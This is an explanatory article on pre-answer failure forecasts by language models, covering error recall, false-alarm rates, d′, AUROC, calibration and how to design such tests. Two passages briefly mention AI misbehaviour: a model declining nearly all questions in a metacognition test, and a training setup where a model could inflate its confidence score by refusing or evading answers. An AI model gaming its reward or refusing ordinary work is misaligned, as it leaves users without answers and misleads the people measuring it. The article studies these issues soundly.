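# Can language models predict their own failures before answering? Pre-answer forecasts and the measurement of error recall

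## What counts as predicting a failure before answering?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, so when given a question, it produces an answer. People use these models to look up facts, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and some of what the models produce is wrong. Wrong answers tend to read like right ones, so researchers have tried to get a warning from the model itself. Kale (2026) observes in *Beyond Calibration* that most of them ask for this warning after the model has answered. They can also ask earlier, when the model has only the question. The model's estimate at that stage of whether it will answer correctly is a pre-answer forecast, and a forecast that it will answer incorrectly is a failure flag.

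What a good forecast would look like depends on how the model arrives at an answer in the first place.

### How a language model produces an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program running the model samples one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it samples a token that marks the end.

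Asked for the capital of Australia, a small and fairly weak model might give Canberra, the correct answer, a probability of 0.6 and Sydney, a tempting mistake, 0.4. (These figures are invented, and a real model would spread a little probability over other words.) If it is asked ten times, each time in a fresh conversation, it will answer Canberra about six times and Sydney about four. The model is the same in every run, but its answer is picked at random according to those probabilities. An operator can instead have the program always take the most probable token, a setting engineers call temperature zero, and repeated answers then mostly agree. When a model reasons at length before it answers, the runs can diverge at many more points, since each token changes the probabilities of everything that follows.

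A language model turns input text into output probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which turns long lists of numbers into other long lists of numbers. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The activations for the question exist before the model draws any token of its answer, and anyone who runs the model on their own machines can record them. A small classifier, called a probe, might therefore detect a warning of failure in the activations, even if the model doesn't state one in words.

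### Before, during and after the answer

There are three moments at which someone can estimate the chance of success, and each offers different information. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the estimates before and after the answer as two separate probabilities. Before the answer there is only the question to go on, so the quantity is

P(correct | question),

the probability of a correct answer given the question. It averages over all the answers that the model might draw. One can measure it by brute force: run the model many times on the same question, mark each run 1 or 0, and take the mean. For the weak model and the Australian question it is 0.6. Finlay and colleagues add that this mean describes the present model's chance on the question, and not how hard the question is in itself. Some researchers train models to give the number directly, under the name P(IK),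 for "I know".

After the answer there is much more to look at, and the quantity becomes

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer).

A judge who knows geography perfectly would put the probability that the answer is correct at 1 on the runs that ended in Canberra and at 0 on those that ended in Sydney. Averaging these values, weighted by how often each answer comes up, gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, the earlier figure. In general, the probability before the answer is the weighted average of the probabilities after it.

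A consequence is easy to miss. The best possible forecaster, asked before each of the ten runs, would say 0.6 every time and could not point to the four that will go wrong, because nothing in the question settles which way the draw will fall. If post-answer judgements beat pre-answer forecasts, then, that alone does not convict the model of poor self-knowledge. At temperature zero the excuse disappears. The question now fixes the answer, near enough, so the true probability is 0 or 1, and any number in between reflects what the forecaster doesn't know. (A real model is also a long way from the perfect judge. Having just written "Sydney", it may go on to rate Sydney highly, for whatever reason made it write "Sydney" in the first place.)

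During the answer, the estimate can draw on the question and the reasoning so far. If the model has begun by writing that Sydney is the largest city but that parliament sits elsewhere, its chance of being right has risen from 0.6. If it has begun with the opera house, that chance has probably fallen. Finlay and colleagues place their early estimate before all reasoning, which is the sensible place to draw the line between a forecast and a later estimate. Reasoning about the question is already part of answering it, even if no answer has appeared yet. If estimates made after reasoning counted as forecasts, a model could work out the whole solution, check it, and report the result as a forecast.

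Kale tried to separate the stages through the wording of the prompts. He gave two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, only the question, asked how likely they were to solve it on a scale from 0 to 100%, and told them not to attempt it. In a fresh prompt, he then asked for the answer with written reasoning. In a last prompt, he showed the model the question and its own answer and asked for the probability that the answer was correct. For the Australian question, this procedure would produce a city and two probability estimates, one from before the model answered and one from after. The difference between the estimates shows how much seeing the answer changed the model's estimate.

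Some measures of confidence don't ask the model for an estimate, and these are harder to classify. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) describes two. The first reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D in a multiple-choice question. The model computes these before it samples a letter, which would make them a forecast, but they also determine its answer, except for the random draw. The second asks the model the same question many times and uses the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. This method requires finished answers, so it counts as a post-answer measure even if no user sees them.

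### One question or a whole test, a yes or a number

If a model gets 70 questions right on a 100-question quiz that includes the Australian question, a forecast of "70 out of 100" is exactly correct. That forecast is useful to someone deciding whether to use the model at all, but it doesn't show which 30 answers to check. Forecasts for individual questions can have the same limitation. If the model gives every question a 70% chance of being answered correctly, it is perfectly calibrated because its stated probabilities match its success rate, but its forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. Finlay and colleagues warn of this case when explaining why they don't rely on calibration alone.

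The opposite can also happen. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, a paper on how people monitor their own memory, point out that a person's confidence can be too high on every item yet still rank every success above every failure. Errors are much easier to catch with this defect than with the opposite one. If a model gives 95% confidence where it will succeed and 85% where it will fail, flagging every question below 90% catches all the failures and none of the successes. If it gives 70% throughout, no cut-off can separate the two.

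A forecast can be a number or a plain yes or no, and a cut-off turns the number into a yes or no. The choice of cut-off can greatly change error recall, the share of a model's actual errors that it flagged in advance. Suppose the weak model forecasts 0.6 on the Australian question, which is its true chance of answering correctly. If only forecasts under 0.5 count as failure flags, the model flags none of its ten runs, including the four it gets wrong. If the cut-off is 0.7, it flags all ten, including the six it gets right. Error recall on this question rises from 0% to 100% without any change in the model. Nelson and Narens faced the same difficulty with human subjects and called it a major problem: a method has to separate how accurate someone's judgements are from how readily that person says yes.

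### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists studied similar questions about human memory long before language models existed, and researchers now borrow their terms. Most people have been unable to recall a name but felt certain that they would recognise it. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether that feeling is accurate in two experiments with 22 and 16 subjects. The subjects first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions. For each one they missed, they predicted whether they would recognise the right answer. They then took a multiple-choice test on the same questions, such as choosing the largest planet in the solar system from Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Their predictions distinguished fairly well between the answers they would recognise and those they would not, and Hart concluded that the feeling is a relatively accurate indicator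 of what is in memory.

Dozens of experiments followed his design, and Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, summarise their usual result as reliably above chance but far from perfect. In one of their own experiments, 32 students each answered questions until they had missed 21, then compared the missed questions three at a time, picking those whose answers they felt most likely to recognise. The rank correlation between that feeling and success on a four-option test averaged 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The test itself explains some of the shortfall, because a person who knows nothing about a question still guesses correctly a quarter of the time, and a person who can rule out the wrong options can answer correctly without recognising anything. Multiple-choice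 tests of language models also allow lucky guesses, which no forecast could predict.

A pre-answer forecast also differs in timing, because it comes before any attempt, while Hart's subjects had already tried and failed to recall the answer. The closer match is the quick judgement that Nelson and Narens compare to a quiz-show contestant pressing the buzzer. People can judge fairly accurately whether they could recall an answer, and can do so faster than they can recall it.

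In the experiments in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), people's early feeling that they knew an answer came from familiarity with the terms of the question, not from early access to the answer. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, defends a related account for answers that people have tried and failed to recall. On this account, the feeling depends on how much partial information comes to mind, and is only as accurate as that information.

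On either account, a question about the capital of Australia can produce a misleading feeling of knowing, because its words are familiar and Sydney comes to mind at once. Nelson and Narens use this example to show how the feeling goes wrong when someone retrieves the wrong answer. They also report that students typically had a stronger feeling of knowing about questions they had answered wrongly than about those they had left blank, although they later recognised the right answers to the former no more often. This is discouraging for anyone who wants models to flag their failures, because a model that always answers makes only the kind of error about which people feel too sure.

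### Monitoring and control

Nelson and Narens place such judgements in a wider scheme. They divide the mind's work between an object-level, which learns and remembers, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops an activity. Someone trying to remember the capital of Australia uses both. They keep searching while the feeling of knowing is strong enough and give up when it fades. The stronger the feeling, the longer people search before giving up without an answer. Among human judgements, the feeling of knowing during a search is the most similar to an estimate made partway through an answer.

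Nelson and Narens treat people's introspective reports as a student of optics treats a telescope. They study what the reports show correctly and what they distort, rather than trusting them as early astronomers trusted the telescope. This approach suits language models well. A model's statement that it will fail is data to compare with whether it then fails.

Kale borrows terms from research on human metacognition, calling his early signal a feeling of knowing and his late one a judgement of learning. But Nelson and Narens use "judgement of learning" for a prediction of how someone will do on a later test of something they can recall now. They call an estimate of an answer already given a retrospective confidence judgement. Using the same terms for people and models also does not show that the same mechanism is at work. Steyvers and Peters note that human confidence is usually thought to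 rest on a separate evaluation of what one has perceived or remembered, and that language models may not make such an evaluation unless a prompt asks for one.

Timing matters in practice because a system can use an early warning to decide what to do next. Kale lists what a system might do with a confidence signal: look something up, ask the user to clarify, pass the question to another model, spend more computation on it, or decline to answer. If the warning comes before the answer, the system can search for "capital of Australia", or call in a stronger model or a person, before it spends any time on reasoning that leads to Sydney. If the warning comes after the answer, the system can still correct a quiz answer, though it has already done the work of producing it. That is too late if the "answer" was a payment or a deleted database. Based on his two models, Kale judged that today's forecasts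 are not good enough by themselves to guide such decisions. False alarms also cause unnecessary searches or interrupt a person over a question that the model would have answered correctly.

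## What is error recall, and which figures must go with it?

A model that flags its failures in advance can fail to flag a question it then gets wrong, or flag one it would have answered correctly. To count both kinds of mistake, a researcher needs the model's answer to every question, including the ones it flagged.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions. Before each one it forecasts whether it will answer correctly, and it then has to answer whatever it forecast, which makes every answer a forced answer. It gets 200 questions wrong. It flagged 60 questions in advance, and 40 of those turn out to be among the 200. (These figures are invented.)

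| | Answer wrong | Answer correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 780 | 940 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Error recall is the share of the wrong answers that the model flagged:

error recall = P(flag | wrong) = 40 / 200 = 20%.

Three other shares come from the same table:

error precision = P(wrong | flag) = 40 / 60 ≈ 67%

false-alarm rate = P(flag | correct) = 20 / 800 = 2.5%

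error base rate = P(wrong) = 200 / 1,000 = 20%.

Error recall and the base rate are both 20% here by coincidence. People easily confuse recall with precision because both have the same numerator, the 40 errors that the model correctly predicted. Precision helps a user decide whether to believe a flag, while recall is needed to estimate how many errors will occur without one. In this example, two-thirds of the flags are correct, but the model did not flag 160 of the 200 errors.

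The same gap appeared when researchers asked models to find errors in existing answers. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested 12 models on this task and found that the stronger ones had higher precision but lower recall, so precision alone would have made them look like the safest detectors.

The share of forecasts that came true is a poor summary of the table. The model scores (40 + 780) / 1,000 = 82%, but a program that forecast success every time, without reading the questions, would score 80%. Flags raise this score only by the number that are right minus the number that are wrong, here 40 − 20 = 20 forecasts, or two percentage points. Adding flags with a precision below 50% therefore lowers the score, even if they catch many more of the model's errors.

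### One quantity under several names

The term "error recall" has no standard definition, but engineers have computed the quantity for years. *Resilience Design Patterns* (2016), a guide to keeping very large computers running despite faults, defines recall as the fraction of errors or failures that a system detects and indicates. *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction* (2011) ranks a program's word labels by confidence and plots precision against recall of the incorrect labels, from 10% to 100% recall. In robotics, *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) measures safety by recall, the proportion of failures that the monitor intercepts.

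Readers may miss error recall in papers on confidence because the standard formulas depend on which outcome counts as "positive". For error recall, the positive outcome is a wrong answer. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), which concerns image classifiers, and *Learning Confidence for Transformer-based Neural Machine Translation* (2022) instead take correct outputs as the positive class. A wrong answer that the model flags is then a "true negative", and error recall is called specificity or true negative rate. *Evaluation Evaluation a Monte Carlo study* (2015) calls it inverse recall.

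Under that convention, the same 1,000 forecasts in the table have a recall of 780 / 800 = 97.5% and a precision of 780 / 940 ≈ 83%, which makes the forecaster look excellent. Only the false-positive rate would reveal the problem, because it is now the share of errors that the model did not flag, 160 / 200 = 80%, or one minus error recall.

### Recall costs nothing without a limit on false alarms

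A model can reach an error recall of 100% without any self-knowledge by flagging every question. Its false-alarm rate is then also 100%, and its precision equals the base rate, 20%. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models three options before each of 72 questions: answer directly for full credit if correct, ask for a hint and earn half, or decline and take a quarter. DeepSeek's R1 declined 98.6% of the time. If Cacioli had forced it to answer and counted each refusal as a flag, its error recall would have been near 100% almost regardless of its answers.

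Flagging 30% of questions at random does no better, since the model will flag about 30% of its errors and about 30% of its correct answers. The useful measure is therefore recall minus the false-alarm rate. Cacioli uses this difference for a decision made after answering, when the model may withdraw its answer. His "withdraw delta" is the withdrawal rate on incorrect items minus the rate on correct ones. The same subtraction for the 1,000 forecasts gives 20 − 2.5 = 17.5 percentage points. The difference is zero if the model flags everything or nothing, and about zero if it flags at random.

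Sometimes a budget limits how many cases can be checked. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) studies programs that judge whether a text is favourable to a person or organisation it names, and singles out the 10% of their judgements with the lowest confidence. The error rate in this tenth is 42.22% on one test set, against 13.18% overall, and 33.59% on another, against 7.60% overall. The tenth therefore contains 0.10 × 42.22 / 13.18 ≈ 32% of all errors in the first set and about 44% in the second. The second set has higher recall despite lower precision because its overall error rate is lower. A budget also caps recall. Even a perfect forecaster limited to flagging 10% of cases could catch at most 76% of the errors in the first set, and the 60 flags in the invented example could catch at most 30%.

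Precision depends on the base rate, and the formula takes two steps. Write r for error recall, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate. Out of N questions the model gets bN wrong and flags rbN of these. It gets (1 − b)N right and flags f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the first group of flags divided by all flags:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

With r = 0.20, f = 0.025 and b = 0.20, precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.02), or 67%. If the model instead answered an easier set of 1,000 questions and got only 50 wrong, with r and f unchanged, it would flag 10 of the 50 errors and about 24 of the 950 correct answers. Precision would fall to 10 / 34, or about 30%. The model would still flag 20% of its errors, but most of its flags would interrupt people unnecessarily.

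The odds make the reason plain. A flag multiplies the odds of an error by r / f, which is 8 in this example. It turns odds of 1 to 4 into 2 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 into 8 to 19. Once fewer than one answer in nine is wrong, false alarms outnumber correct flags. At a 5% base rate about 94% of the forecasts come true, and forecasting success every time would be right on 95%. (In practice r and f may shift too, since the errors left on an easy set may be of a different kind.)

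Published results can hide how far precision would fall if errors were rarer. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) had models judge written sentences, including false ones they were likely to produce. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it judged immediately and 58.2% when it reasoned in writing first. With reasoning, its accuracy was 73.5% and its F1, a combined score of precision and recall, was 68.7%. If all three figures refer to the same pool of sentences, they imply that half the sentences were false, with a precision of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 11%. If only 5% of the sentences were false, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 21%.

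### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

Error recall depends both on how well a model can tell which questions it will get wrong and on how readily it predicts failure. Two models can therefore have the same recall but differ in what they can foresee, or have very different recall despite foreseeing their errors equally well. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two kinds of case apart from the readiness to say yes. Nelson and Narens raised this problem about human subjects.

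The theory pictures the model's doubt about each question as a single number. Across the questions it will answer correctly, these numbers form a bell curve. Across the questions it will get wrong, they form a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards more doubt. The model flags a question when its doubt exceeds some criterion. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is its sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The position of the criterion, c, is its willingness to flag. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, give the formulas for a choice between two responses. Applied to flags they are

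d′ = z(error recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(error recall) + z(false-alarm rate)],

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(0.5) = 0. For the 1,000 forecasts z(0.20) = −0.84 and z(0.025) = −1.96, which gives a d′ of about 1.12 and a c of 1.40. A neutral criterion would be 0, so this model is very reluctant to flag.

Next, hold d′ at 1.12 and let the model flag more freely, until it raises false alarms on 20% of its correct answers. Then z(error recall) = 1.12 − 0.84 = 0.28, and recall is about 61%. The same calculation works for any false-alarm rate:

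| False-alarm rate | Error recall | Error precision | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 20% | 67% | 82% |
| 10% | 44% | 52% | 81% |
| 20% | 61% | 43% | 76% |
| 56% | 90% | 28% | 53% |

Every row describes a model with the same ability to foresee its errors, yet recall more than quadruples from top to bottom while the share of forecasts that come true falls by 29 points. Cacioli's subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a model's willingness to predict failure either, since it gives 17.5 points in the top row and 41 at a false-alarm rate of 20%. A small difference may mean that a model can't tell its errors from its correct answers, or only that it rarely predicts failure.

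There is good evidence that models differ in their willingness to predict failure. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models for yes-or-no forecasts before answering. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which ones were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to seem before they predicted failure. A prompt can also change this threshold. Servajean and Servajean gave three models sentences to sort into two classes and, in some runs, warned that one of the two replies carried a high risk. OpenAI's GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky reply in every task. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 mostly did the same, though some of their shifts were too small or uncertain to count. In most comparisons, d′ changed little. This experiment tested answers, not forecasts, but researchers who compare one model's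 flags under a stern prompt with another's under a neutral one should expect the difference in prompts to distort the comparison.

Which criterion is best depends on what mistakes cost. Going from the first row to the row at 20% catches 82 more errors and raises 140 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a false alarm. For a model that states trustworthy probabilities there is a general rule. Let M be the cost of a missed error, F the cost of a false alarm and p the chance of a correct answer. Not flagging costs (1 − p)M on average and flagging costs pF, so the model should flag whenever

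p < M / (M + F).

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. If a missed error is four times as bad, the cut-off is 80%. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) base a score on this kind of choice in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*. They object that standard tests always require an answer and don't account for how confidence should guide decisions under different attitudes to risk.

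The 61% is an extrapolation based on the assumed bell curves. One pair of figures isn't enough to test that assumption, because any recall and false-alarm rate strictly between 0 and 100% yield some d′. A researcher needs graded confidence, not just yes-or-no forecasts, to measure how recall changes across cut-offs.

### What meta-d′ corrects for

A measure that doesn't depend on how willing a model is to predict failure can still mix skill at the task with skill at judging its own answers. Suppose a model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. If it is very good at this, nearly all its errors fall on borderline reviews, where its confidence is low anyway, so confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones very well. If it is poor at the task, it also makes mistakes where the evidence looked strong, so confidence separates them badly. The better sorter will seem to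 judge its own answers better, even though it may only be better at sorting.

Psychologists developed meta-d′ to deal with this, and Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should adopt it, or an alternative with fewer assumptions, for language models. The researcher first computes an ordinary d′ from the model's choices between the two classes. This differs from the 1.12 above, which came from flags. The model also rates its confidence in each choice. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer, who bases confidence on all the evidence that went into the choice, would need to produce the model's ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the ordinary d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the available information, and a lower ratio means that they reflect only part of it.

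In one of their tasks, the models had to detect whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence. GPT-5's d′ was 126% larger than DeepSeek's and 130% larger than Mistral's. Meta-d′ is the M-ratio times d′, so comparing meta-d′ without correcting for d′ would have made GPT-5 appear to have much more self-knowledge than the other two. GPT-5's M-ratio was also higher, but the researchers could not call the differences meaningful. Across all three tasks, the M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to about 0.90.

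Meta-d′ has drawbacks for pre-answer forecasts. It needs a task with two possible responses, so it doesn't apply to an open question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" It also assumes that confidence draws on the same evidence as the choice. Servajean and Servajean note that the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) can exceed 1 when more information arrives between the choice and the confidence rating. With a pre-answer forecast, the extra information can arrive after the forecast and before the choice, so a ratio below 1 might reflect only the timing. They add that recent work disputes whether the M-ratio is independent of task performance and bias. Where meta-d′ doesn't fit, the simplest safeguard is to compare models with similar error base rates.

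### Scores that summarise many cut-offs, and scores that fix one

The most common summary of graded confidence is AUROC, the area under the curve of error recall plotted against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For the bell curves with a d′ of 1.12, it is 0.79. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing models that make different numbers of errors. But it gives equal weight to parts of the curve that no operator would use. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 2.5% of correct answers gets an error recall of 20% from this model, which can't be determined from the AUROC alone.

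AUPR is the area under a plot of precision against recall. When errors are the positive class, a forecaster that ranks at random scores roughly the error rate. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this baseline for their predictions of model failures in *Adversarial Concept Search*. The bell-curve model scores about 0.50 when 20% of answers are wrong and about 0.21 when 5% are, so AUPR scores can't be compared directly between models with different error rates. *Robot-WATCHDOG* and *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) both favour precision-recall plots when one class is much rarer than the other, because false alarms then affect the score as they would affect actual use.

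AUPR depends heavily on which class is treated as positive. With correct answers as positive, the same model at a 20% base rate scores about 0.93. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) reports AUPR both ways. It tests how well the spread of a small Qwen3 model's token probabilities, measured after the model has answered, separates right answers from wrong ones on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. AUPR was 0.90 for correct answers and 0.41 for errors, with an AUROC of 0.74. The 0.90 alone would give a false idea of how well the method finds mistakes.

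Another approach is to fix the recall and report the false-alarm rate needed to reach it. In *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025) report the false-positive rate at 90% recall, which is the share of correct answers a method flags when it catches 90% of errors. For the bell-curve model it is 56%. They tested ways of scoring finished answers to school mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini had an AUROC of 0.880 when it judged whole solutions, higher than the 0.843 of a model they had trained for the purpose. But the trained model reached 90% recall with false alarms on 44% of correct solutions, while GPT-4.1-mini could not exceed 81% recall without flagging everything. The answering model's own stated confidence could not exceed 13% recall without flagging everything, because the model gave the other 87% of its errors the highest confidence it ever expressed.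 No cut-off can separate those errors from correct answers with the same score. The false-positive rate at 90% recall reveals this problem, which AUROC partly hides.

F-beta combines precision and recall at a single cut-off:

F_β = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall).

In F-beta, a β above 1 gives more weight to recall and a β below 1 gives more to precision. F1, with β = 1, is the usual choice. The 1,000 forecasts have an F1 of 0.31, while flagging every question scores 0.33. With β = 2, the scores are 0.23 and 0.56. F-beta ignores the 780 correct answers that the model rightly left unflagged, so a model that flags every question can score higher than one that flags selectively. The same caution applies to the finding in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* that detectors often had a lower F1 than a random baseline. Moran and Whiting plot F-beta over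 a range of β to represent different attitudes to risk, but they count "yes, I can answer this" as the positive forecast, so their recall measures how many successes were forecast, not how many errors. Under that convention, the 1,000 forecasts have an F1 of 0.90, and a model that never flags anything has 0.89.

### Well calibrated, with no error recall

The Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) require stated probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. To compute ECE, a researcher sorts forecasts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The best possible ECE is zero.

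Three invented models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. The uniform model forecasts an 80% chance of success on every question. The two-level model forecasts 90% for half the questions and 70% for the other half, and its success rate in each half exactly matches the forecast. The boastful model forecasts 100% on the questions it will get right and 99% on those it will get wrong. Servajean and Servajean use this extreme case to show that a model can have high sensitivity but poor calibration.

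| | Uniform | Two-level | Boastful |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 0.198 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.150 | 0.196 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| False-alarm rate at 90% recall or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Error recall, flagging below 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the three models are perfectly calibrated, yet neither flags a single error at the ordinary 50% cut-off. The uniform model can't separate its errors from its correct answers at any cut-off, as one would expect from Finlay and colleagues' warning about calibration. The two-level model can partly separate them. If it flags every question with a forecast below 80%, it catches 150 of its 200 errors but also flags 350 of its 800 correct answers. It flags nothing at 50% because its forecasts never fall that low. A calibrated forecaster flags a question at that cut-off only when failure is more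 likely than success, and a capable model may face few such questions. A well-calibrated model can therefore have an error recall of zero at 50%, which mainly shows that this cut-off is wrong for anyone who wants warnings.

The boastful model has the worst Brier score and the worst ECE, though an operator who set the cut-off at 99.5% would catch every error with no false alarms. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it correctly ranks the two-level model above the uniform one. But the gain is only 0.010, and a slightly more accurate estimate of the overall success rate could easily improve the score more than a much better ability to find errors.

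Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses "calibration" only for the match between confidence and accuracy, and "sensitivity" for the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Moran and Whiting use "calibration" for how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about whether models are well calibrated even when their findings are consistent.

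### A minimum report

Error recall is meaningful only alongside the false-alarm rate. If models give graded confidence, researchers can set the same false-alarm rate for every model, say 10%, and compare recall at that rate. If the forecasts are plain yes or no, researchers can only report each model's recall with the false-alarm rate it produced. In both cases, they must also report the error base rate. With these three figures and the number of questions, a reader can reconstruct the two-by-two table and calculate precision, or estimate it for a setting where errors are rarer.

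The report should also include a threshold-free measure, since any single cut-off may be unrepresentative. AUROC is the natural choice for comparing models, and AUPR with errors as the positive class is a useful addition when errors are rare. Neither is useful for yes-or-no forecasts, which require d′ instead. It assumes that the model's underlying confidence is normally distributed for both correct and incorrect answers.

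The last figure is error recall on confident errors alone. Some wrong answers come from wavering. The model that answers Canberra six times in ten and Sydney four times will reveal its uncertainty to anyone who asks it repeatedly, with no forecast at all. Another model might answer Sydney every time. Repetition doesn't help there, and a forecast that did catch the error would be worth much more. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, measure the difference on multiple-choice questions by output consistency:

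consistency = 1 − H / log(number of options),

where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if every option is equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. With four options, a model that gives Sydney 97% and each of the others 1% has a consistency of about 0.88. The formula contains no reference to the right answer, so a reliable mistake scores as high as reliable knowledge.

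Overall recall can look acceptable even when a model predicts none of its confident errors. Yax and colleagues trained ten models to forecast their own accuracy. On several of their datasets, the forecasts strongly overestimated success where a model reliably chose a wrong option, because they tracked consistency more closely than correctness. Suppose 80 of the 200 errors in the running example count as confident under a stated consistency cut-off, and the model flagged 4 of them. Its other 36 correct flags fell among the 120 less consistent errors. Recall is then 20% overall, but 30% on the less consistent errors and 5% on the confident ones. A report should give that 5% alongside the false-alarm rate on equally confident correct answers, because flagging 5% of answers at random would be expected to catch 5% of the errors too. With only 80 errors in the group, chance alone could also move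 the figure by several points.

A brief report on the invented model would state that it answered 1,000 questions and got 20% wrong. It flagged 20% of its errors at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, with a d′ of 1.12. It flagged 5% of its 80 confident errors.

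## How should a test of pre-answer forecasts be set up?

Two researchers can put the same questions to the same model and report very different error recall if they grade its answers differently or if only one lets the model reason before it forecasts. Some of these choices shift the figure by only a few points, while others affect whether it measures foresight at all.

### One conversation or two

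A forecast that stays in the conversation becomes part of the input to the answer. After writing "I will probably get this wrong", a model may hedge, give up or take more care, so the forecast can help cause or prevent the failure it is supposed to predict.

Giving up distorts the results most, because it raises the forecaster's scores without improving its forecasts. The invented model flagged 60 of 1,000 questions and got 40 of those wrong. If it had seen its own flags and answered "I don't know" to all 60, it would have made 220 errors instead of 200 and flagged 60 of them. Error recall would have risen from 20% to 27% and precision from 67% to 100%, while the false-alarm rate would have fallen to zero.

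Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) met a version of this problem in training, in *Confidence Before Answering*. Their models write a confidence score and then an answer in a single output, which has the practical advantage that the score arrives after about ten tokens. They warn that if training improves accuracy first and confidence afterwards, a model can raise its confidence score by changing its answers, for example by refusing or evading. They therefore reward the two parts separately, the score for matching the model's success rate and the answer for being correct. This removes the incentive to answer badly, but the answer can still depend on the confidence stated before it. A researcher who tests a model this way should also run the same questions without a forecast and compare error rates, separately for flagged and unflagged questions.

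Asking for the forecast and the answer in separate conversations avoids the problem. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and prompted them separately to write the programs. Yax and colleagues used the same question and options in both prompts. The forecast prompt opens with "You are going to be asked to guess your likelihood to be right" and ends with "Accuracy prediction:", while the answer prompt ends where the letter of an option should follow.

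If the forecast and the answer come from separate prompts, both prompts have to describe the same task. In one test, Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could answer without seeing the multiple-choice options. That forecast can be scored fairly only against answers given without the options. The pre-answer prompt in *Beyond Calibration* doesn't mention that Kale will later have the model reason in writing. A model could reasonably forecast its chance of answering correctly without written reasoning and then do better than it predicted.

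Sometimes researchers want to study the effect of the shared history itself. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in one conversation and left its earlier attempts and their outcomes in view, to find out whether it learned from them. The ninth forecast in such a series can draw on that history as well as the question, so it should be counted separately from the first.

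### Forecasting without solving

The simplest way to keep a model from solving the problem before it gives a forecast is to tell it not to. Kale wrote "Do not solve it at all, simply reflect on your confidence", and the prompt in *LLM Microscope* (2025) includes "Provide only the confidence score, without answering the question". A model may ignore such an instruction, and the rest of the prompt may undermine it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) wrote "DO NOT solve the problem" but then told the model to think briefly about the complexity of the reasoning, the number of steps and the ways it might fail. This may undermine the instruction because it is hard to count the steps of a solution without sketching one.

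The order of the reply also matters. Moran and Whiting asked, "Do you think you can answer this question correctly without any additional information?" and required a brief explanation followed by true or false. A model could therefore write a solution in the explanation before giving its verdict, and on competition mathematics, models trained to reason often did. If the verdict had come first, the visible explanation could not have influenced it, because a model writes from left to right.

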